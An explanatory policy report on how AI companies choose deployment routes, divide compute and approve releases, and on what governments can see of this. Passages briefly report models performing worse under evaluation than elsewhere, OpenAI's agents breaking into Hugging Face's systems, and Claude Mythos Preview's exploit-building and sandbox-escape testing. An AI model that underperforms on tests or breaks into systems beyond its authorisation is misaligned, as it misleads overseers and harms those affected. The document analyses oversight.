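# How companies choose uses for powerful AI models, and how governments can anticipate them

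## Deployment choices and what governments can see of them

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing software or operating a computer. Developers train such a model by running very large amounts of text, images and other data through a network of numbers, and adjusting those numbers until the network's outputs become useful. The leading models each cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, make them. A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable models. Laws that use the term define it by computing power and revenue.

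Training determines little about how a general-purpose model will be used. The same model can draft legal documents, take notes for a doctor and write code, and the company that deploys it may have had no part in making it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, gives the example of a company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. The report also distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other software.

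Deployment means putting a model to work on real tasks, inside or outside the company that built it. It involves a series of choices. The developer decides whether to use the model at all, whether to offer it to its own staff or to outsiders, and which outside customers to accept. It chooses safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering harmful inputs and outputs, and checking who customers are. It also chooses what the model will be used for, partly through the products it builds and partly through a usage policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model.

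Many developers tie some of these choices to a safety framework, a published policy on what safeguards a model needs before it goes into use, depending on its test results. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Every use also consumes compute, the chips and running time needed to train and run models, so serving one group of users can leave less for another.

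### The routes from model to use

Internal deployment is use of a model by the company that developed it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. Staff may have the model write code, analyse data or help to design its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) use the term more narrowly, for systems available only within the developing organisation. That definition can miss cases where a company sells a model and its own staff also use it, sometimes in a version with fewer restrictions. An unreleased model is one that few or no people outside its developer can use. Outsiders learn little about a company's internal use beyond what it chooses to publish, because there are no customers to talk about it.

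Companies also build models into their own products, such as chatbots and image generators. Outsiders can try the product, read its terms and notice when its behaviour changes, but they often cannot tell which model is running or what it could do without the product's limits. In some products, users never interact with the model directly. Elon Musk wrote that Grok, his AI company's model, would read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. Kwon and Casper treat this as internal deployment, but to users it is part of the product, so the distinction between internal deployment and deployment in a product can be unclear.

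Under a restricted release, the developer gives access only to selected, vetted customers. The restriction may be permanent or a step towards a wider release. Outsiders learn about the model only from the company's announcement, if it makes one, and from what customers are willing and allowed to say. Independent researchers can test the model only if they are among those given access.

General release means access for anyone who accepts the terms and pays any fee. Some developers offer the model only through an app. Others let customers send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and some also let them fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular job. Outsiders can see more of a general release than of any other kind of deployment. Anyone, including a civil servant, can open an account and test the model, and Kwon and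 Casper list the signals that follow once a system has outside users: user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. But only the customer and the developer can see the traffic itself, and a person who complains to a company's chatbot may not know which developer's model it uses.

A company that releases a model with open weights cannot reverse the decision. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 were both released this way in 2025. A developer can fix a fault in a model it hosts for all users at once, or switch the model off, but with open weights it has to publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues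 point out that determined users can still find the model elsewhere or keep it on their own machines. Open weights also make safeguards much easier to remove. Capable models are affected too, since at the end of 2025 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests.

Open weights let researchers and governments examine a model in unusual detail without asking the developer for access, but they make its uses hard to track. People who run the model on their own hardware leave no record with the developer, so even the developer has no overall picture of what they do with it.

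Companies often deploy a single model through several of these routes, one after another or at the same time. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, and think a growing number will probably stay there, possibly for as long as they are in use.

### Existence, capability and use

A government may not know that a model exists, what it can do, or what people use it for. These gaps need different remedies, but discussions of AI oversight easily conflate them.

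When a company releases a model, governments can see that it exists. They learn of an unreleased model when the company mentions it, someone leaks it or a law compels disclosure. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model that had not been released solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, at gold-medal level. Outsiders could infer from the result that the model existed and was strong at mathematics, but not what OpenAI's staff were doing with it.

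People learn what a model can do mostly by testing it, which requires access and often gives uncertain answers even then. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before deployment do not reliably predict how a system will perform in practice. In one study they cite, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. In other experiments, models have performed worse under evaluation than they do elsewhere, so a low score does not always mean that a model lacks the capability being tested.

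How a model is used depends on what people decide to do with its capabilities, so a government can't predict its use from capability tests alone. Suppose a developer trains a model that finds contradictions in long files. A government laboratory with full access plants 1,000 contradictions in a set of files, and the model catches 960. The laboratory now knows this capability about as well as anyone could. The developer might use the model to check its own contracts, or sell it to insurers looking for grounds to refuse claims, to defence lawyers looking for weak points in witness statements, or to a foreign tax service. An insurance regulator would need to prepare for the sale to insurers, and a justice ministry for the sale to defence lawyers, but the test result can't show either of them which use to expect. To find out, someone would have to look at sales plans, contracts or records of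 use.

Testing can rule out some uses. If the model had caught only 40 contradictions, hardly anyone would have wanted it for any of these jobs, and the laboratory could have said so. Testing can also suggest which uses deserve attention, but it cannot show which one the company has chosen.

Companies know some of the relevant facts that governments lack, a situation called information asymmetry. Bengio and colleagues list several things that developers know, including the training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests. They accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private, such as protecting intellectual property, but note that secrecy can also hide questionable practices.

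Companies may also not know all the uses of their own models. A few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, which makes it hard for developers and regulators to follow everything that a given model supports. A reporting requirement can therefore reveal a company's existing sales plans, but not a use that a customer's customer has only just thought of.

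### The public bodies involved

In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes voluntary agreements with developers. It leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. It also tests models from developers that have no agreement to give it access. For example, it did its own assessment of GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai published the model's weights in June 2026.

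The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its present name uses "Super Intelligence", in line with an executive order of September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write that term instead of "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order gives both terms the same legal meaning for now, so the name does not mean that the centre deals only with machines cleverer than people.

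The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that is now part of the Cabinet Office. It tests leading models before and after release and informs ministries about emerging capabilities and risks.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026 the office has also had enforcement powers, which the Commission sets out in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office can request information, request access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The office prefers to start with technical talks and use these powers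 only when talks are not enough.

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of large frontier developers' conclusions about catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers must submit the summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

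These arrangements address the three kinds of ignorance unevenly. Notification to Brussels shows that a model exists, while CAISI and UK AISI mainly investigate what models can do. California's summaries come closer to showing how a model is used, but they cover only catastrophic risks from use inside the company. The developer in the invented case could probably deal openly with all four bodies without mentioning insurers.

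Timing is another difficulty, since obligations in AI apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders, according to Kwon and Casper. They compare this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before they begin testing. If a problem with a hosted model is discovered late, the company can still change its filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. With open weights, prevention has to happen before publication, because a recall order could bind the developer but could not retrieve the copies that other people already hold.

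Acting early also carries risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts on limited evidence may entrench a measure that does not work, while waiting for proof may leave the public unprotected. How a government should weigh these risks depends on what determines the uses a company chooses for a powerful model, and on how a public authority could learn of that choice in time to act.

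## How revenue and scarce computing power steer models towards uses

Companies rarely have enough compute to do everything they would like with a powerful model. When they choose its uses, they are therefore partly deciding how to allocate compute, which they do all the time and seldom announce.

Two kinds of cost affect that choice. Marginal cost is the expense of producing one more unit, such as the flour in one more loaf. Opportunity cost is the value of what a company gives up by using a resource one way instead of another. In the 2026 Stratechery essay *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that opportunity cost is the one that matters for AI. Chips cost far more than the electricity they consume, and their owner has paid for them whether or not they run, so nobody leaves them idle to save money, and the owner has to decide whose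 work to run on them.

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rents computing power to other organisations. After Azure grew more slowly than analysts expected, the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, explained on an earnings call quoted by Thompson how Microsoft had divided its computing power. Microsoft had first met the growing demand from its own applications, including the office assistant M365 Copilot and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. It had then provided for research and product development, and Azure's customers got the remainder. Hood added that Azure's growth would have passed 40% if Microsoft had given it all the AI chips that came online over two quarters. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft's own products earn higher margins and bring in more over a customer's lifetime.

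Azure had enough demand, but Microsoft had more lucrative uses for the same chips. A forecast of AI's spread based on what outside customers wanted to buy would therefore have been too high.

### Dividing a fixed amount of compute

A simple formula captures this kind of decision. Suppose a company has C units of compute and n possible uses for it. Let cᵢ be the compute it gives to use i, and Vᵢ(cᵢ) the value it gets in return. The company chooses the amounts so as to

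maximise V₁(c₁) + V₂(c₂) + … + Vₙ(cₙ), subject to c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ = C.

A company divides its compute best when one more unit would add the same value in every use that receives any. Economists call that added value the marginal return. If an extra unit would add more value in research than in serving customers, the company would gain by moving compute to research until the two marginal returns were equal. A use can therefore have a very high total value and still receive no more compute, because the next unit would add little.

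In an invented example, a company divides 100 units of compute among outside customers, its own products and its own research. The value of each use is Vᵢ = aᵢ ln cᵢ, where cᵢ is the compute it receives and aᵢ is a weight for how much the company cares about it. Because the natural logarithm, ln, flattens as cᵢ grows, each extra unit of compute adds less value than the one before. Total value is highest when the marginal return, aᵢ/cᵢ, is equal across the uses, which means each use gets compute in proportion to its weight.

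| Situation | Outside customers | Own products | Own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 5, 3 and 2; 100 units | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Research weight doubles to 4; 100 units | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Research weight doubles to 4; 120 units | 50 | 30 | 40 |

Suppose the company's managers come to think research is worth twice as much as before, perhaps because the model has become good at it. At the old division, one more unit of compute would now add 0.2 in research and 0.1 elsewhere. The company therefore moves compute to research until one more unit would add 0.12 in every use, which cuts outside customers' supply by a sixth. This can happen without anyone deciding to restrict access. Customers might notice slower answers, tighter usage limits or higher prices, but they could attribute these to many other causes.

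If the company's total compute grows by 20% at the same time, even those signs disappear, because the new chips all go to research while customers and products keep what they had. AI companies have been adding compute quickly, so outsiders may easily miss a large shift towards internal work.

Real companies differ from this example in several ways. The logarithm gives every use at least a little compute, but a company can drop a use if even the first unit of compute would earn more elsewhere. The formula also treats the uses as independent, although research makes later products more valuable and customers' payments fund later chips. Value also need not mean profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company, which develops the Claude models, as a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people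 its conduct affects and with its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

### Selling access, building products or keeping the model

The weights reflect what a company expects to gain from each use, and people in the industry disagree about where the largest gains lie. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) collected many of their arguments in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about models that could contribute meaningfully to developing frontier AI, and counted the interviews in which each argument came up.

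Money is the most common reason to sell access, and came up in 10 interviews. Developers spend heavily before they earn anything. One start-up founder said they need to raise another $20 billion every year, and have to show investors growing revenue to do it. A company that holds a model back may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

Developers also know little about most of the fields in which their models could be useful. A researcher at a frontier company argued that this gives developers vast incentives to trade with others instead of automating everything themselves. For example, the developer of the previous section's hypothetical model can measure how many contradictions it finds in long files, but an insurer knows which ones matter in a claim. By selling access, the developer lets customers look for profitable uses at their own expense.

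A developer can instead build and sell its own product around the model. This makes most sense when its lead over rivals is narrow. A customer that buys only access to the model can switch to one nearly as good by changing a small part of its software, so competition pushes the price down. A product that holds a firm's documents and that its staff have learned to use is harder to leave. Thompson, in Stratechery, expects both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep adding features that compete directly with software companies. But a developer that sells its own products has to learn each field itself, and may end up competing with firms that buy its models.

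Competitive advantage was the most common argument for keeping a model private, and came up in 12 of the interviews by Field and colleagues. If a developer sold its rivals a model that speeds up AI research, the model would help them as much as it helps the developer. Ten interviews included the argument that scarce compute is better used internally. One former frontier-company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. If that is right, few outside customers could outbid the developer's own research team.

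Another reason for secrecy is that a model is much harder to copy through distillation if outsiders can't query it. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but rivals can do it too. Thompson quotes a statement in which Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

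Some uses, such as trading, also lose value as more people adopt them. A model that spots underpriced shares can make its owner a great deal of money, but if ten funds use it, they will all try to buy the same shares, and the price will rise before most of them have bought any. The owner may therefore earn more by trading alone than by selling access. The same is true of bidding in auctions and negotiating, where one side gains because the other lacks the tool. Taking notes for doctors is different, since one clinic's notes are no worse when another clinic uses the same model. Secret use is therefore more likely in fields where an advantage depends on others not having it, and a government that wants to anticipate secret use could begin with those fields.

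Companies can combine these strategies. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that developers would train a large model, keep it private and distil it into cheaper models for sale. The public would keep seeing new releases while the most capable model stayed inside the company. Participants in three interviews also said that secrecy may not protect an advantage for long, because staff change employers, spies steal information and rivals make the same discoveries independently.

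A company's existing business also affects which uses it chooses. Thompson argues that Meta gives up little by serving the public, because it already earns advertising revenue from consumers and has no cloud business or large set of corporate customers competing for its chips. OpenAI's huge consumer audience, by contrast, uses compute that companies would pay more for. Thompson also recommends that Meta publish the weights of its Muse models to weaken the pricing power of rivals that sell access to theirs.

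The same action can also have several motives. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, it cited the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Thompson pointed out that a shortage of compute, high prices and the threat of distillation were commercial reasons to do the same. Outsiders cannot tell from the restriction how much each reason counted. This matters for prediction because a restriction caused by a chip shortage may end when new chips arrive, even if the danger remains.

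### What researchers expected companies to do

Field and colleagues also asked the interviewees whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. Of the twenty who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public deployment, and six gave mixed answers, including three who thought it would vary by company. The interviewees generally used "internal" to mean closed to the public and commercial customers, but not necessarily to government agencies.

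The paper's abstract gives a different count, with 17 of all 25 expecting advanced coding or research models to be increasingly reserved for use inside companies or governments. That is a weaker prediction than saying a company will keep a particular model private, and it allows for a growing gap between what companies use and what they sell.

The sample is small and probably unusual, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The team invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. It found some through published papers and conference workshops, and ten through personal networks and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Field alone sorted the arguments into themes, while Claude classified each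 person's position on the main questions.

The reasons interviewees gave are more useful than the percentages. Financial pressure and scarce compute each came up in ten interviews, as reasons for opposite choices, as one would expect if companies face a real trade-off. In another seven interviews, people raised the possibility that a government would stop a company from keeping such a model to itself. One interviewee thought the FBI would raid the company. If companies believe this, they have a reason to release a model early, but also to say little about one they have kept.

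### Anthropic's accounts as a test

Predictions about what companies will do can now be compared with one company's accounts. Anthropic filed its prospectus, a disclosure that US law requires before a public sale of shares, on 26 October 2026, and added third-quarter results on 2 November. The figures show where its money came from and, less clearly, where its compute went.

Enterprise customers who pay according to use brought in $13.1 billion, or roughly 80%, of Anthropic's first-half revenue of about $16.3 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Under this pricing, a customer whose software agent runs all night brings in far more than one who asks an occasional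 question. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to improve Claude at long, repetitive computer work, and less reason to improve it at things that people value but use only briefly.

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or more than $8 billion, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. No customer exceeded 10% in that period. Revenue was more concentrated in 2025, when two unnamed customers each provided 12%, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Customers this large can affect which abilities a developer works on and who gets compute first, though the published figures don't show whether any has done so.

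Anthropic also reaches many customers through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Sales through these companies made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. They also invest in Anthropic or supply its compute, and they sell their own AI models. Anthropic warns in the filing that they could favor those models. Microsoft ranks its own applications above Azure, which shows how such a preference might work.

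The filing gives some support to the argument for building products. Among customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, more than half used both the Claude Platform and at least one of Anthropic's own applications in the third quarter, up from around 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. So Anthropic often sells access and products to the same firms.

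Between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. So a company's models can be used on a large scale in ways it did not choose. Some outside experts whom Fried cites believe that much of this revenue came from distillation. If they are right, rivals were paying Anthropic large sums to copy its models, and the loss from copying has to be weighed against that income.

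#### Where the compute went

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* compares this total with the cost of serving paying customers and estimates how Anthropic divided the rest.

| Compute and infrastructure cost | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
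| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Spending on serving paying customers more than doubled, but its share of the total fell from 44% to 27%. The share for training, research and internal use rose from about half to about two thirds. This resembles the last row of the invented example, in which growth in total compute lets research expand without taking compute away from customers. Someone who watched only the service to customers would have seen it grow and missed the change in shares.

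Anthropic describes its compute in the filing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". In the amended version, it adds that it assigns capacity where it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. This is close to the rule of equal marginal returns. But Anthropic does not disclose how it measures productivity or decides the split, so readers can see the result but not the weights behind it.

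In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute it spent on serving customers, and it said that customers wanted more compute than it had. A company that cared only about revenue in those six months would have moved chips from research to customers. Anthropic kept about two thirds of its spending in training, research and internal use. This rough comparison suggests that it expected a very high return from them. The marginal return on sales was probably lower than the seven-dollar average, because extra customers might have paid less and cloud partners take a cut.

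High research spending is not evidence that Anthropic plans to keep its models private, because much of the money trains models that it will later sell. Anthropic also doesn't entirely fit the forecast that companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves. It sells Claude, which wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, according to Financial Express. Anthropic may have better versions internally, but it has not had to choose between using Claude for its own development and offering it to others.

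#### Commitments that push towards sales

Anthropic has also taken on obligations that would make it costly to stop selling. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. CNN Chile reports that about $69.8 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which is $67.8 billion. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive a bad year, but the payments average more than $100 billion a year until the end of 2030.

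The company owes much of this money even if Claude is little used, while many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn quotes the company as writing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." The interviewees who stressed financial pressure appear to have been right that it is strong, at least for a developer without another large business to support it. Google or Meta could probably keep a model private for longer.

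Because of these commitments, Anthropic would still have the chips and owe the money if demand fell. With fewer customers competing for the chips, the opportunity cost of using them for research would fall, so the unused capacity would go to research. Internal use could then expand sharply just as the company's public business was shrinking. But Anthropic would also need cash, which would push it to lower prices and seek new kinds of customer, perhaps including some it had earlier turned down.

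Anthropic is short of computing capacity for now. It buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeds this supply it turns to short-term deals, which cost more per unit. These deals cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter, about half of its compute spending. Along with a $2.0 billion charge for a donation programme, they were the main reason for an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The total C in the formula is therefore not quite fixed, because a company can increase it at a rising price. Anthropic evidently thought the extra chips were worth the loss, but its accounts do not show whether customers or researchers got them.

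#### Models that build their successors

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means repeatedly using AI to develop better AI. In this reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This is a commentator's summary, but it fits the company's research spending and would explain why the company gave up immediate sales.

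Anthropic was more specific about timing in the amended filing, writing that it may "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety framework, which it defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo. In the allocation example, this kind of progress raises the weight on research. If a unit of compute produces twice as much useful research as before, the company has reason to move chips towards research, and customers have to offer more to keep their share.

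The company also warns investors that using its models to produce later ones could pass flaws from one generation to the next, and that these flaws could be hard to find or fix, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* reports that the company has already delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. A forecast based only on revenue and compute would have missed that delay.

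Anthropic's accounts do not show how much compute goes to Claude's work on its successors, because research and development costs combine the training of new models with staff use of existing ones. Investors may not mind, since both are meant to produce future revenue. But if this total doubled, a government could not tell whether Anthropic was training a larger model to sell or had delegated more of its research to its existing models.

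## How companies decide who may use a model and for what

Revenue and compute help explain which uses a company wants to serve. Before it sells a powerful model, the company also has to decide whether the model is safe to sell, to whom, and on what terms. Staff at the large developers test what the model can do, compare the results with the thresholds in the company's safety framework, choose safeguards and customers, and send the case to senior managers for approval, roughly in that order. The company may later widen or withdraw access.

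The frameworks apply to only a small part of what a model might do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, also concentrates on catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects.

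### Tests and thresholds

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. It reaches "Critical" if it opens a new route, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

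Version 3.4 of the RSP, which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns models that people trust with sensitive systems and that could sabotage those systems, and the fourth concerns models that could automate research or dramatically speed it up. Cybersecurity has no threshold of its own. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for cyberattacks, weapons, AI research and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs.

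OpenAI begins with automated tests. If the results are unclear, it adds slower tests, such as attacks by outside experts or laboratory studies. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals.

Such tests become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced on 7 April 2026, solved all 35 challenges it was given from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench in each of ten attempts. A perfect score shows only that the benchmark was too easy, so Anthropic relied more on trials with real software and on its staff's judgement.

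That judgement was also decisive for the threshold on automated research. Technical staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled the overall pace of progress, partly because researchers need compute to test their ideas. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, mainly because staff who used it every day did not think it could replace senior researchers. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. A government could not have checked the conclusion from test scores alone, without access to those staff.

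### Safeguards and the final decision

When an OpenAI model might cross a threshold, staff describe its capabilities in one report and the planned safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reads both and can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

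At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, make the final decision. They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Both must approve the risk assessment only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. The officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships. Google DeepMind's framework assigns the decision to an "appropriate corporate governance function", which must accept a written safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical level.

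At all three companies, the people who approve a release work for or govern the business that will earn money from it. Anthropic must, however, commission an outside review if a model crosses the research threshold and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information. The trust can also ask for an outside review at any time.

These procedures also need people to carry them out. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still has the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded it in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Readers cannot tell from the published framework which account is correct.

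Companies can also change the rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or when every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. It can still choose to pause at other times.

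OpenAI's framework also refers to competitors. The company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anyone using either framework to predict a release would therefore need to know what other developers are about to do.

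#### GPT-6 Astra as a test of the process

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. It had also extended its monitoring, which used extra compute equal to about 20% of the compute being monitored.

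On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it made the model generally available (*Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after the first warning.

So the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework caused delay and expense, but did not keep the model from the public. Outsiders would struggle to judge whether 27 days was enough, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided what counted as sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had already called it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. The process does sometimes stop a release, at least temporarily. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

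### Why Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting its own staff use it widely. Wide internal use began on 24 February 2026.

Further testing showed that Mythos Preview could find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, and could often turn them into working attacks with little human guidance. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had exploited a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, though in a test setting without some of the browser's normal defences. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that outside testers thought would take an expert more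 than ten hours. It failed in a simulated industrial network, and it found no new way out of a well-configured, up-to-date sandbox (an environment meant to contain it).

Anthropic decided to let only a small number of organisations use the model, to find and repair flaws, because attackers could use the same abilities. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz compares this with GPT-2, a much weaker text generator that OpenAI at first withheld. OpenAI acted out of general caution about an unfamiliar technology, whereas Anthropic had working attacks as evidence of the danger.

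Anthropic stated in a footnote that the RSP did not require this decision. Some critics concluded that the policy had failed to catch a danger serious enough to keep a model off the market. A more favourable reading is that Anthropic acted on a danger that its policy did not cover. Either way, an official with only the RSP and the test results would probably have predicted a general release.

#### The partners and their terms

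Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. Its outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. A repair to Linux or a widely used browser protects far more people than a repair to one company's private system, so choosing these organisations makes sense if the aim is to fix as much as possible before attackers have similar tools. The choice also gave some firms an advantage over their competitors. JPMorganChase, for instance, was the only bank among the launch partners.

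The terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens the model produced, but promised up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations, which had to meet entry requirements. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

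Anthropic monitored three types of request but did not block them for partners, because defenders sometimes need to build an attack to show that a flaw is real. It also explained in the system card what it planned to do in later models for the public.

| Type of request | Example | Glasswing partners | Plan for general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing a computer worm | Monitor | Block |
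| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Monitor | Block in many or most cases |
| Dual use | Finding vulnerabilities | Monitor | No general block announced |

#### Security or commercial advantage

The previous section mentioned three commercial explanations for the restriction: scarce compute, high prices and protection against copying. The terms of Project Glasswing and Anthropic's later behaviour provide some evidence about each.

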